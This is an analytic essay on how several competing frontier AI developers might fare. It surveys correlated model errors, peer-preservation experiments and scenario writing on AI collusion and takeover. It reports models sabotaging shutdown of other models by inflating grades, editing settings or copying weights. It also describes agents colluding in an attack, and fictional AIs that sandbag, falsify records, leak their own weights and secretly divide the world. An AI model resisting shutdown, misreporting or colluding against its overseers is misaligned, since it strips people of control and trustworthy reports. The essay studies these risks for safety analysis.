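The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. DeepSeek trained R1 on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed to comply with those limits by slowing the connections between chips. The restrictions evidently didn't stop Chinese companies from building models close to the frontier, but they may have slowed those companies down, since nobody knows how good R1 would have been with unlimited H100s.

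By the same calculation, halving a follower's computing power sets it back roughly two and a half months if it can keep buying chips at the usual rate, and four and a half if it can't. That delay is modest at today's pace, but it is longer than DeepCent's total lag in August 2027.

Chips would matter less if progress came mostly from better algorithms. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argues that algorithms have dominated the growth in models' abilities in recent years, though computing power remains perhaps the most important resource for research. Ho and colleagues had estimated a more even split, with algorithms accounting for a little over half of the yearly improvement.

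Anthropic also disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That is only about 30 times the roughly 3.3 × 10^24 operations that DeepSeek used for V3-Base in 2024, by a common rule of thumb. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter backslashN (2026) saw this as bad news for treaties that rely on monitoring large datacentres, because smaller, unmonitored ones may soon be enough. Another commenter replied that the largest Claude models could still have used more, since Anthropic said only "most".

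Algorithms are easier for a follower to acquire than datacentres, because researchers can take what they know to a new job. But running AIs also takes chips, so once AIs do the research, export controls would hold China back more than they did when DeepSeek needed 512 chips for R1.

### Do Chinese developers still release their best models?

Moonshot and Z.ai still publish their models' weights, but no longer on launch day. Moonshot launched K3 in mid-July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. K3.1 Pro had been on sale for nearly two weeks when TechNode reported the release of its weights in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Z.ai had planned a similar wait for GLM-5.3.

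A two-week delay hardly matters to a defender, but changes to the model may matter more. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking data before it released the weights. Finding flaws to fix them takes much the same skill as finding them to attack, so a town relying on K3.1 Pro to check its waterworks might have a weaker tool than the model's general scores suggest.

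These companies could also stop releasing their weights at any time. Open weights help a company that is behind win users, but a company that took the lead would have more reason to keep its model private. Beijing might also prefer to keep an AI with military value secret. The two newest Chinese models are therefore weak evidence of what a Chinese developer would do with something like Agent-4.

### If the leader stops releasing models

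R1 is good evidence against a lasting monopoly. OpenAI had more money, better chips and a secret method, but kept its lead in reasoning models for only a few months. Anyone who expects a single discovery to put one company permanently out of reach has to explain why OpenAI's reasoning method didn't do so.

R1 doesn't refute AI 2027's claim that a lead of a few months is enough when the leader's AIs have made research so fast. The scenario came out three months after R1 and already has DeepCent two to six months behind OpenBrain.

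The scenario also rules out most of the methods Chinese companies have used to catch up. OpenBrain publishes nothing and catches the last spy. It sells Agent-3-mini, which rivals could distil, but keeps Agent-4 for its own research, so rivals can't train on Agent-4's answers. DeepCent also can't compare its models with Agent-4, as DeepSeek could with o1.

Some of this is already happening. Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in its article on the charts, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), that the November model is well above Fable 5.2 in general ability. OpenAI also has an unreleased model from November. Companies have always finished models before selling them, so this may be ordinary delay. It would be more worrying if the delays grew longer while the unreleased models did more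 of the research.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic writes that AI systems have begun to automate more of the work of building their successors, and proposes publishing how much of it they do. Pilz, Heim and Brown anticipated in a 2023 footnote that a leader with capable enough AIs could use them to improve chips and algorithms, and so increase its efficiency faster than anyone else.

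No leader can prevent a follower from benefiting from its own more efficient algorithms. But at the pace Ho and colleagues measured, a company with a sixth of OpenBrain's computing power would need a year to reach OpenBrain's starting point through better algorithms alone, and the scenario's takeoff lasts nine months. To remain competitive, the follower would need AIs that speed up its own research nearly as much as OpenBrain's do.

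## Would several powerful AIs check one another or fail together?

Even if several companies stay close to the leader once AIs are doing the research, that protects people only if at least one of the AIs is trustworthy. Adding more AIs helps only if they don't all go wrong for the same reason.

Nobody knows how likely a leading AI is to be misaligned, but suppose for illustration that the chance is 70 per cent for each of four AIs. If they fail independently, the chance that all four are misaligned, leaving people with no trustworthy AI, is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 per cent. If a single cause makes either all four misaligned or none, that chance is still 70 per cent.

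The AIs' failures are probably partly correlated. In the third column of the table, there is a 50% chance that a common cause determines the outcome for every AI, and otherwise they fail independently.

| Number of AIs | All misaligned, if failures are independent | All misaligned, if a common cause decides half the time | All misaligned, if they always fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
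| 4 | 24% | 47% | 70% |
| 10 | 3% | 36% | 70% |
| 100 | almost 0% | 35% | 70% |

Ten companies are much safer than four if their failures are independent, but going from ten to a hundred adds almost no safety if a common cause decides the outcome for all of them half the time.

However, independence makes it less likely that all the AIs are trustworthy. With four independent AIs, the chance is less than 1 per cent, compared with 30 per cent if they succeed or fail together, so at least one of the independent AIs is almost certainly misaligned. Independence is still better if one trustworthy AI can hold off three misaligned ones, as Buterin hopes, but worse if one misaligned AI is enough to cause a catastrophe.

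### Why rivals might share a flaw

In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 becomes misaligned because of how OpenBrain trains it, so another company that used the same methods could get the same result without copying anything. Kokotajlo expects DeepCent's AI to be misaligned too, because DeepCent has been racing just as hard. Competition itself would then be a common cause of misalignment.

Demski argued that thousands of companies might still use similar methods and data, and pointed out that an AI can start to act like another AI after training on data that contains the other's output. DeepSeek's base model, for example, learned from web pages that included many answers by OpenAI's models. In the scenario, DeepCent goes further and steals Agent-2, and the stolen copy is hardly independent of the original.

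Still, the AIs would not necessarily all fail in the same way. Companies choose different rewards, write different rules for their models and take different amounts of care. If misalignment depends on such details, one company might avoid it even if another doesn't.

### How similar are different models' mistakes?

When two AI models give the same wrong answer, their errors may have a common source. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens on multiple-choice questions. Among 349 models answering about 12,000 questions, two models that were both wrong had chosen the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. Among 71 models answering another set of about 14,000 questions, the figures were 60 per cent and about 33 per cent.

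Some of this agreement may be harmless. One wrong option is often more plausible than the others, and a mistake in the answer key can make two correct models appear to share an error.

The more worrying result is that more accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. Among the 71 models, other things being equal, agreement was about 2 percentage points higher when two models came from the same company and about 14 points higher when both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Among the 349 models, the increases were roughly 7 points for a shared company and 5 points for higher accuracy.

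Models from different companies can also be very similar. When a Google model and one from the company Writer both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more than 99 per cent of the time. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two models.

Kim and colleagues also simulated firms that use AI to choose job applicants. Each firm interviews the quarter of applicants it ranks highest. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen AI model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but an applicant whom one model underrates can't count on the other 19 firms to judge them independently.

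Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Good models agree often just because they are both right, so the measure takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most there could be:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each get 80 per cent of five-option questions right. By chance, both are right on 64 per cent and choose the same wrong answer on another 1 per cent, which makes 65 per cent. If they actually agree on 79 per cent, their similarity is 0.14 / 0.35, or 0.4. Independent models would score 0 and identical ones 1. (The full measure also uses how confident each model is in each option.)

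Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with other developers' models in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, as nearly all commercial models are.

Similar models also graded one another leniently. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. One of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71 per cent of a much smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51 per cent against 41). All nine judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

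These experiments measured mistakes about facts and reasoning, so they provide much less evidence about goals. Two AIs could make all the same mistakes in chemistry even if one was loyal and the other was not. Both studies also relied mainly on multiple-choice tests, and Goel and colleagues don't claim to know what causes the similarity.

The results matter more directly for whether an honest AI can catch a dishonest one. If the two share blind spots, the dishonest AI can look for a flaw that it has trouble seeing itself, and the honest AI will probably miss that flaw too. The results also make it less likely that rival companies' training methods differ enough for their AIs' alignment failures to be independent, but that is an inference from how AIs answer exam questions.

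### Traits that spread through training data

An AI can also pick up a trait from another AI's output when no human reader could see the trait there. In a 2025 experiment, Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model to love cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a "student" model on the rest. After this training, the student was more likely to name cats as its favourite animal, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. If a hostile goal could spread in the same way, a company's AI might pick it up from a rival's data without the company noticing.

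Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that subliminal learning is fragile. LoRA saves compute by training a small add-on to a model and leaving the original parameters unchanged. The student models learned most with medium-sized add-ons, and the effect disappeared when the researchers trained all of the parameters.

The effect also depended on the wording around the question. In a test with wolves, one student mentioned a wolf in 50 per cent of its answers when given the same opening instruction as in training, but in only 13 per cent with no instruction. The figure before training was 9 per cent. Llama 3.1 didn't show the effect.

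Subliminal learning therefore seems unlikely to spread much misalignment between rival companies' models. Ordinary distillation seems a more serious risk, because it trains a model to imitate a rival model's answers, including any bad behaviour in them.

### Models that protect other models

Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested whether one AI would report honestly on another if this led to the other's shutdown. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, describes the set-up, which borrows the name OpenBrain for its imaginary company. One model grades another's work or manages the files that contain the other's weights. Documents in the system show how well the two have worked together. If the first model does its task properly, the company will shut the other one down, and nobody asks the first model to prevent this.

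All seven models that Kahn lists sometimes prevented another model's shutdown, by raising its grades, changing the shutdown settings or copying its weights to another server. In 99.7 per cent of trials, Google's Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a model it had worked well with. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused the task openly and argued that the other model deserved an appeal. The published paper, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, adds Claude Opus 4.5 and reports that models sometimes protected even those that had been uncooperative.

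*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication by a second team, suggests that the models don't protect other AIs out of solidarity. The team confirmed the main result on five of the models, although its rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original rates by more than 20 percentage points. It then replaced the threatened AI with a human employee who would lose their job over a low grade. The four models tested this way protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI.

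So the models may be reluctant to harm a colleague, or may be role-playing a loyal one. Dawn Song, who led the original research, told Fortune that her team doesn't know the reason. The false report matters more than the reason to anyone relying on one AI to report another. But a general reluctance to get colleagues into trouble is probably easier to correct than a preference for AIs over people.

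*From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* describes testing one model each from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek on decisions about shutdowns. The four responded in three different ways: overriding the decision, refusing on moral grounds and complying fully. This is modest evidence for independence, since a government with all four would have had at least one that followed the instruction.

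AIs from a single developer have cooperated on a much larger scale. Shivam (2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to take security tests separately, found a way to exchange messages, and that around 700 of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The incident doesn't show what AIs from rival developers would do.

### Why AIs with different goals might make a deal

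AIs don't need the same goals to collude, which here means to cooperate secretly against the humans they are supposed to serve. Collusion can benefit them for the same reason that peace treaties benefit countries. Suppose two equally strong AIs could fight for control of the world, and the war would destroy a fifth of what they want. Each would have an even chance of winning the remaining 80 per cent, worth 40 per cent on average. If they split everything without a fight, each gets 50 per cent.

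In AI 2027's race ending, only DeepCent-2 really understands what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same in Agent-5's place. Their goals differ, but in 2028 they agree to support each other against the humans. Each gains control of a huge arms industry by telling its own country's military that the other side is building terrifying weapons. They then propose Consensus-1. The governments think it is a peace settlement, but it carries out a compromise between the two AIs' own goals.

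The scenario also explains why neither AI has to trust the other. Once AIs know how to give a new AI exactly the goals they want, they can build one that will always obey a treaty. They then replace themselves with it step by step, while each side inspects the other's progress. If one side cheats when the replacement is 30 per cent complete, it has to fight the 30 per cent of its own machines that already obey the treaty, as well as all of the other side's. Hiding datacentres is also risky, because the new AI will hunt for them.

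This protects the agreement less well at the beginning. When the replacement is 1 per cent complete, an AI that cheats still has almost all of its own machines, so the AIs would need some other reason to keep to the agreement during the first steps. They would also need a solution to alignment that works for them, which AI 2027 assumes they have by then. Somewhat weaker AIs might want such a deal but be unable to make it safely.

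### Would one of them inform on the others?

Finnveden thinks if there are several misaligned superintelligences and no aligned one, they will probably be willing and able to overthrow humanity together and divide the gains. Davidson asked why they would side with each other rather than with some group of humans. A single AI could expose the plot, and people can openly offer a reward to any AI that does.

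According to Davidson's argument, people have some protection even if every AI is misaligned, because one of them might inform. The argument is also a reason to want many different AIs. If ten AIs each independently had a 10 per cent chance of informing, the chance that at least one would inform would be about 65 per cent. Ten copies of one model would probably all make the same choice, so the chance would stay close to 10 per cent.

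In a comment under Kokotajlo's post, GideonF suggested that humans could offer one of three AIs 80 per cent of all future resources for helping them defeat the other two. If the three AIs split the world equally instead, each would get a third.

Whether a smaller offer would work depends on the AI's goals. Suppose the plot has a 60 per cent chance of success, and an informer would have an 80 per cent chance of getting its reward. An AI that always wants more can expect a fifth of everything from the plot (60 per cent of a third), so humans would have to offer it more than a quarter to inform. Finnveden doubts that they would credibly offer that much and thinks it would be a serious loss if they did.

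But an AI may have *diminishing returns*, with each extra share of resources worth less to it than the last. If 1 per cent of the world's resources would satisfy it nine-tenths as well as a third would, informing is worth 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 to it and the plot only 0.6, so it would prefer the safer, smaller reward. It might also worry that another AI would inform first and leave it with nothing.

Davidson thinks humans are better placed to make safe offers. They have courts and contracts that they are committed to upholding, while the plotting AIs plan to break the law and lie, which makes their promises to each other less believable. He compares them to revolutionaries who turn on each other after destroying the rule of law. Finnveden replies that the AIs wouldn't rely on promises. They would try to make sure each kept some bargaining power after the takeover, as the two AIs in the scenario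 do with Consensus-1.

Humans would also have to make the offer in time. Finnveden put the chance of this below 50 per cent, even if offering AIs a large share of future resources would prevent a takeover. Davidson accepted that superintelligent AIs would eventually become good at pursuing useful deals while humans might not, but noted that a few people could make an offer without everyone's agreement. Finnveden thought a few people would struggle to give an AI legal rights that others couldn't later take away, though an AI with modest wants might settle for a large amount of bitcoin.

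### Can humans check what an informer tells them?

Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, thinks ordinary humans can't make a real deal with a superintelligence, because they couldn't enforce it or check that it was genuine. The AI would betray them as soon as it no longer needed them. Asking the AI for tools to verify its promises wouldn't help, since it would make tools that didn't work. Even a mathematical proof could exploit a bug in the program that checks it, or mislead people about what it proves.

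This is a strong objection to any deal that puts a misaligned superintelligence in charge of defeating the others, because if it wins, people face one hostile AI instead of three. The objection is weaker against a deal in which the AI first hands over evidence, and humans shut down the plotters themselves and then reward the AI. Humans would have to trust the evidence, but not the AI's promise about its future behavior. They would also have to keep the informer under control, which might be possible if it is only slightly more capable than they are. Ruthenis's objection concerns superintelligence, so it is a reason to make such offers early, before AIs become that capable.

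An AI informing on another would need evidence that people could understand. Davidson's examples are an AI caught trying to copy its own weights out of the company, or experiments showing that it knew the right answer and hid it. An AI that plots carefully might choose only plans too complicated for an informer to explain, but it would then have to give up many simpler ones. The accused AI could also accuse the informer, and Finnveden expects that, once AIs reach some level of ability, humans will no longer be able to tell which AI is misaligned or which technical plan would leave them in control.

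### What would make a rival a real check

A government that wants its AIs to check one another should therefore get them from several developers that use different training methods and don't train on each other's output. It could give the AIs the same difficult questions and measure how similar their mistakes are, as Goel and colleagues did. Very similar mistakes would be a clear warning, but different mistakes wouldn't prove that the AIs' goals were independent.

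A shared method can be safer than several different ones. If one company found a technique that cut the chance of misalignment from 70 to 20 per cent, the other three in the earlier example should adopt it. Even if the four AIs then always failed or succeeded together, the chance of having no trustworthy AI would be 20 per cent, slightly lower than the 24 per cent if each had an independent 70 per cent chance of failing.

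The overseers need to be independent as well. In AI 2027, OpenBrain uses Agents 2, 3 and 4 to monitor Agent-5, but Agents 2 and 3 are obsolete, Agent-4 is colluding with Agent-5, and Agent-5 designed much of the monitoring system. A rival's AI would be a better monitor if it reported to people outside OpenBrain who could stop Agent-5.

Those people would still need a way to tell which AI was right. A majority vote won't help if three of the four AIs share a flaw. It is safer to have the AIs argue about things people can test for themselves, such as whether a particular line of code lets an outsider take control of a drone. People can't run a similar test to settle which AI has better intentions.

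One AI does catch another in the scenario. Agent-3 notices that Agent-4 gets better at some alignment tasks when researchers add random noise to its workings, as if it had been putting some effort into doing them badly. This evidence is only circumstantial, and it doesn't persuade the committee to stop using Agent-4. A rival's AI would have had to find evidence clear enough to change two of the committee's votes.

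## How do scenarios with several leading AIs turn out?

In July 2025 Kokotajlo asked Buterin to write his defensive story in three to five pages. One page would cover the defensive technology that people could start building right away, and another would describe where events depart from AI 2027. The rest would continue the story to about 2035. The story would have to explain either how OpenBrain's and DeepCent's misaligned AIs fail to take over even though company and political leaders trust them, or why those leaders never come to trust them. Kokotajlo expected the attempt to expose gaps, such as the lack of an explanation for who would build Buterin's honest analysers before Agent-5 could stop them.

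A pseudonymous reader, shanzson, took up the challenge in *Shanzson AI 2027 Timeline*, a version inspired by Buterin. Shanzson shares Buterin's view that AI 2027 may underestimate people's ability to coordinate and defend themselves. But Kokotajlo's own organisation produced the closest test of what near-equal rivals would change.

### Three companies a month apart

In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, the 2026 scenario from AI Futures Project, the two American companies a month behind OpenBrain are NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs. Another difference from AI 2027 is that Agent-4 fights back when people try to shut it down. The author wrote the scenario during a research training programme, and Kokotajlo and Lifland helped choose the events.

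The three companies soon disagree about how their AIs should reason. OpenBrain lets its model think in "neuralese", an internal code that carries more information than words but can't be read by people. NeuroMorph does the same. Elaris tries it, finds that it makes it harder to catch the model cheating on its tasks, and stays with reasoning in text.

All three companies need money, so they put powerful agents on sale by early summer. A hospital network asks NeuroMorph's agent to update the software that dispenses medicines. The agent removes a safety check to make the software faster, and four patients die of overdoses. Its records show that it had identified the danger but not reported it. Congress then makes the companies hand over their models' weights for government testing, and NeuroMorph raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 4 to 9 per cent, compared with 3 per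 cent at OpenBrain.

NeuroMorph's safety research helps Elaris train a neuralese model, Elara-3, that is mostly aligned. By then OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is misaligned. When the suspicions of OpenBrain's staff leak to the press in October, the president orders Elara-3 and Agent-4 to test each other. This comes close to the hope in the defensive replies that a trustworthy AI of similar ability will examine the leading one.

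It only partly works. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is hostile, but Agent-4 has altered its own records and points out everything odd in Elara-3's. The human scientists can't be sure which to believe, but report that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned, and the president orders OpenBrain to shut it down. In AI 2027, the committee kept Agent-4 running when the evidence against it was circumstantial. This government acts on similar doubts, and it has Elara-3 to fall back on.

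By then Agent-4 has arranged for Chinese hackers to steal it and has formed an alliance with DeepCent's AI, soon renamed Deep-2. In November Agent-4 leaks its own weights and offers its services to dozens of governments. The United States counters by offering a share of 15 per cent of its AI computing power, with Elara-3 to run on it, to any country that lets American inspectors search its datacentres for Agent-4. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, refuse because they want an AI that doesn't depend on American goodwill.

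These countries become less safe by running a very capable AI on their own hardware, which is what a simple argument for diffusion would recommend. Many put Agent-4 in charge of aiming drones and missiles. Others don't, but their computer security can't stop it from hiding back doors in their military software. Buterin expects software to be very hard to break into by this stage, and the scenario simply assumes he is wrong.

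### Why the stronger side gives up three-quarters of space

Agent-4 and Deep-2 estimate that they have a 10 per cent chance of taking over the world. Waiting would probably lower it, because Elara-3 will soon be far more capable than either of them. The president has forced OpenBrain to sell most of its computing power to Elaris, which has also absorbed NeuroMorph.

In December an Iranian drone swarm hits an Elaris datacentre, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if American AI keeps advancing. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure but goes no further. With a world war now unlikely, Deep-2 and Agent-4 contact Elara-3 and offer to leave Earth alone in exchange for most of the rest of the universe. Deep-2 gets half of space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 looks after the last quarter for the United States and its allies.

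A quarter of the universe looks like a small share for the human side, which would probably win a war, but humans are averse to risk and the two AIs are not. The AIs could expect only a tenth of everything from fighting, so almost any deal is better for them than war. If people value the whole universe at 100, a quarter of it at 95, and defeat at 0, the deal is worth 95 to them. A war with a 90 per cent chance of victory is worth 90, before counting the people it would kill. If they valued a quarter at only 25, the deal would be attractive only if the war would be very destructive.

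Buterin argued that a high chance of failure would deter an AI from attacking, and in this scenario it does. But a 10 per cent chance of losing everything also deters the humans, and they give up a great deal to remove that risk.

Neither side trusts the other to keep the bargain, so the three AIs design a new AI, again called Consensus-1, to enforce it. It needs special chips that can run nothing else and take nearly a year to make. For the first few months, governments shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power and watch for hidden datacentres. They then gradually restart the datacentres they shut down, once auditors can check that nobody is training AI in them. Elara-3 tells the White House about the division of space, but the other two AIs tell their governments only about an arms control treaty. Humans survive and prosper, but three-quarters of the universe is permanently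 out of their reach.

### What decides the ending

The author thinks that adding competitors intensifies the race, which is dangerous because each company becomes less willing to slow down. More competition also brings powerful AIs to market earlier, which the author counts as a benefit because the public and the government learn what the AIs can do while there is still time to react. It also produces a wider variety of AIs, making both a trustworthy one and a hostile one more likely.

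The race does little damage in this scenario partly because AI 2027's OpenBrain already spends only 3 per cent of its computing power on alignment, and competition can't reduce this by much. If a leader with no close rivals would have spent 30 per cent, a close race could do much more harm.

The benefit of early release depends on how people react to an accident. One reader argued that nobody would care much about four deaths in a hospital. The reader guessed that an AI would have to kill about 10,000 people by accident to change public opinion, and expected bad policy even then. If the reader is right, the government has much less reason to act quickly when the memo about Agent-4 leaks.

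According to the author, an aligned AI has two advantages. It tells the truth about itself, which is easier to keep up than a false story, and humans will support it if they recognise that it is honest. Their support gives Elara-3 enough computing power to overtake its enemies.

A misaligned AI can attack in whichever field is hardest to defend, without asking permission. Agent-4, for example, secretly helps criminal gangs so that frightened governments will hire it to fight crime. Elara-3, which is aligned, wouldn't do this, or would at least ask first. The author believes that Agent-4 and Deep-2 would eventually have taken over if Elara-3 had needed longer to overtake them. So even with an aligned competitor, survival depends on how quickly that competitor catches up.

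Several of the author's choices favour the humans:

- Alignment is easier than in AI 2027. The author is more optimistic about it than the rest of the team, and says this is part of the reason Elaris succeeds.
- Inspectors can recognise Agent-4 on a server even though it tries to hide. The author calls this highly uncertain.
- The treaty works only because people had already invested in ways to check what chips are doing.
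- The deal holds. The author found a collapse into world war just as plausible, and chose peace largely because it was easier to model.

Kokotajlo liked the scenario but found it a bit too fast and too optimistic, although he said similar things often happen in his group's tabletop exercises. He thought the United States might have kept racing and won everything, or a third world war might have broken out. He also admitted that Agent-4 gives up too easily in AI 2027's slowdown ending.

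This partly matches the story Kokotajlo asked for, since misaligned AIs gain great influence and still don't take over. But humans survive because one developer solved most of the alignment problem and a government gave it most of a rival's computers, while air filters and local defences contribute almost nothing.

### A decade to build defences

Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways*, by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers, comes much closer to Buterin's programme. In one of its two scenarios, people build powerful but controllable tools instead of AIs that act on their own. The other describes a d/acc future. The non-profit lists Buterin among the people who contributed interviews and comments, though it says they don't necessarily endorse the result.

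In the d/acc pathway, communities install solar panels and batteries and sell power and services to the grid. If the grid fails, these systems disconnect and keep running. Small local farms and seed co-operatives supplement large-scale agriculture. Scientists split their careers between universities, open-source projects and companies, so they depend less on any one institution.

Yudkowsky asked why anyone would build defences before a disaster. A partial answer is that some defences make money in normal times. A town might buy batteries to lower its electricity bills and later find that they protect it from a hacked power grid. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that batteries are still far too expensive to store several days of power, and that growing food under artificial light is very inefficient. In the pathway, richer communities could afford robust backup systems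 while poorer regions would stay exposed.

The forecasting site Metaculus has questions about milestones in both pathways, open for predictions until 2030. Readers should be able to use them to see whether events are moving toward either pathway.

The pathway only works if AI development leaves enough time for all this. It looks ahead to 2035, but in AI 2027 people have until about December 2027. Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025) presents both pathways as alternatives to the default race towards human-level AI. The pathway therefore doesn't really meet Kokotajlo's challenge to show how defences would work against misaligned superintelligences that leaders already trust, and batteries, for example, wouldn't weaken Agent-5's hold on the government.

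The two sides may be closer on timing than they seem. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). That would give people building such defences five more years than the pathway does.

### Fast or gradual, centralised or spread out

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, sorts scenarios on two scales: whether AI-automated research makes progress fast or gradual, and whether one dominant actor or several competing ones develop the most advanced AI. The centre wrote five scenarios, each with two endings. In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) warn that neither scale is precise.

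AI 2027 describes a fast, centralised future. Buterin accepts the fast progress but wants it spread among many actors. The d/acc pathway is decentralised and more gradual. The 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project is fast and starts decentralised, but becomes centralised when the American companies merge.

The length of the leader's lead is a poor guide to which side of the grid a scenario falls on. Centre for Future Generations requires a lead of at least a year for a "clear front-runner", but OpenBrain wins in AI 2027 with a lead that is never that long.

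The centre's "Take-off" scenario best matches the world Buterin describes. An American company, FrontierAI, and a Chinese one, UnboundAI, release superintelligent AIs within two months of each other, around the end of 2028. UnboundAI publishes the weights of its two smaller versions. Terrorists use one to design a virus, which they release at an airport, but intelligence agencies with their own superintelligent AIs detect the plot. Airlines cancel flights in time, a lockdown stops the outbreak, and only a few people die. Governments then require ultraviolet disinfection in public buildings, monitor sewage and speed up vaccine production. These defences, in place by 2030, are much the same as those Buterin recommends.

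From there the story has two endings. In one, the AIs continue to act broadly in people's interests and the world becomes very rich. In the other, most of them were only pretending to be aligned. Their goals differ, so they negotiate in secret for months and agree to build a successor, Descendent, that will pursue a compromise between those goals. In 2032 bird-sized drones assassinate dozens of political and business leaders in a day. Some of the AIs still care about humans, so Descendent leaves people a group of safe zones with a combined area the size of North America, but only 220 million people are left by 2196.

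Up to 2030 the two endings share the same companies, close race, open models and defences against disease. They differ in whether the AIs were really aligned. That difference was written into the scenario, so it is not evidence about what would happen. But it clearly illustrates the objection to Buterin that good protection against pandemics does little against AIs that already run companies and advise governments.

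These stories also tend to end with a single AI in charge. AI 2027 and the 2026 scenario each have an AI called Consensus-1, and Take-off has Descendent. Two other endings tried for the 2026 scenario, one without such an AI and one in which it upheld many nations' interests, both had problems. There may be a real reason for this pattern, since AIs that distrust one another need something to enforce their agreements.

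The scenarios may also agree because their writers know one another's work. The 2026 scenario took Consensus-1 from AI 2027, and Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the experts who commented on the centre's drafts. The agreement would be much stronger evidence if the three groups had reached it independently.

The centre's set of scenarios is not a fair sample of possible futures either. The centre started with the 512 possible combinations of answers to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether a treaty exists, and kept those it judged consistent, plausible and useful to policymakers. It left out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse because it considered misuse more relevant to policy, not because it thought those futures unlikely. It gave none of its scenarios a probability. The scenarios therefore don't show that open models usually lead to disaster.

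### Harm without a takeover

Even in Take-off's happier ending, where no AI seizes power, people end up with little influence. Factories make goods that nobody understands, AIs run most organisations, and some resources go to mathematical problems that interest the AIs more than they help anyone. Many people partly withdraw from civic life.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, described a much worse version of this in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). Companies adopt software that helps their managers and then replaces them. The most automated companies decide and negotiate faster, so they outcompete the others. Those in materials, construction, energy and robotics begin to trade mainly with one another, and eventually this "production web" can run without human workers. People can't follow what the companies are doing, and a company that slowed down to let them would lose business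 to the rest. In the end, the web uses up or destroys things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

No AI in Critch's story plots against humanity. He attributes the failure to a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that would continue whoever took part in it. If regulators closed one of the companies, another would take over its role. A balance of power doesn't protect against this kind of failure and could make it harder to stop, because no one is strong enough to make everyone slow down.

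Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that the story still depends on misaligned AIs. The companies' owners don't want to die, so an AI that really served them would warn them and help them agree on limits. He also thought competition would take wealth only slowly from people who spend part of it on themselves. For example, if the web's wealth grows 10,000-fold, people whose wealth grows at nine-tenths of that rate end up about 4,000 times richer. Their share falls to 40 per cent of what it was, but they can still afford clean water. This is reassuring for people who own shares and live under governments that protect property, but it applies much less to everyone else.

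In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues extend the worry to governments and culture. They argue that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AIs do the work and the fighting, institutions lose that reason to serve people. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies could resemble an oil state, which can ignore its citizens because it doesn't depend on their taxes. Each loss of human influence also makes the next more likely, since companies that no longer need people can use their money to change the laws that protect people.

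Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, doubted that people would lose influence if developers could align each AI with its user's intentions at little extra cost. People could then ask their AIs how to keep their influence and follow the advice. The disagreement is mostly about whether good advice would be enough. Citizens may know that their government is ceasing to need them and still be unable to stop it, particularly if any country that keeps humans in charge falls behind its rivals.

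AIs that are loyal to individuals, which Buterin wants, would help in Greenblatt's scenario and could also slow the process that Kulveit and colleagues fear. But people would also need some way to agree on limits, which neither close competition nor wide access provides. The table compares the scenarios.

| Scenario | Lead | Alignment | Openness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, race ending | 2 to 3 months over DeepCent, about 6 over American rivals | The leading AIs are misaligned | The best models stay private | Humanity dies in 2030 |
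| AI Futures Project, 2026 | 1 month over American rivals, more than 6 over DeepCent | Elara-3 is mostly aligned; Agent-4 and Deep-2 are not | The best models stay private until Agent-4 leaks itself | Humans survive and keep a quarter of space |
| Foresight Institute, d/acc pathway | No race to a single winner | Not the main concern | Decentralised by design | More resilient communities by 2035, though unequally |
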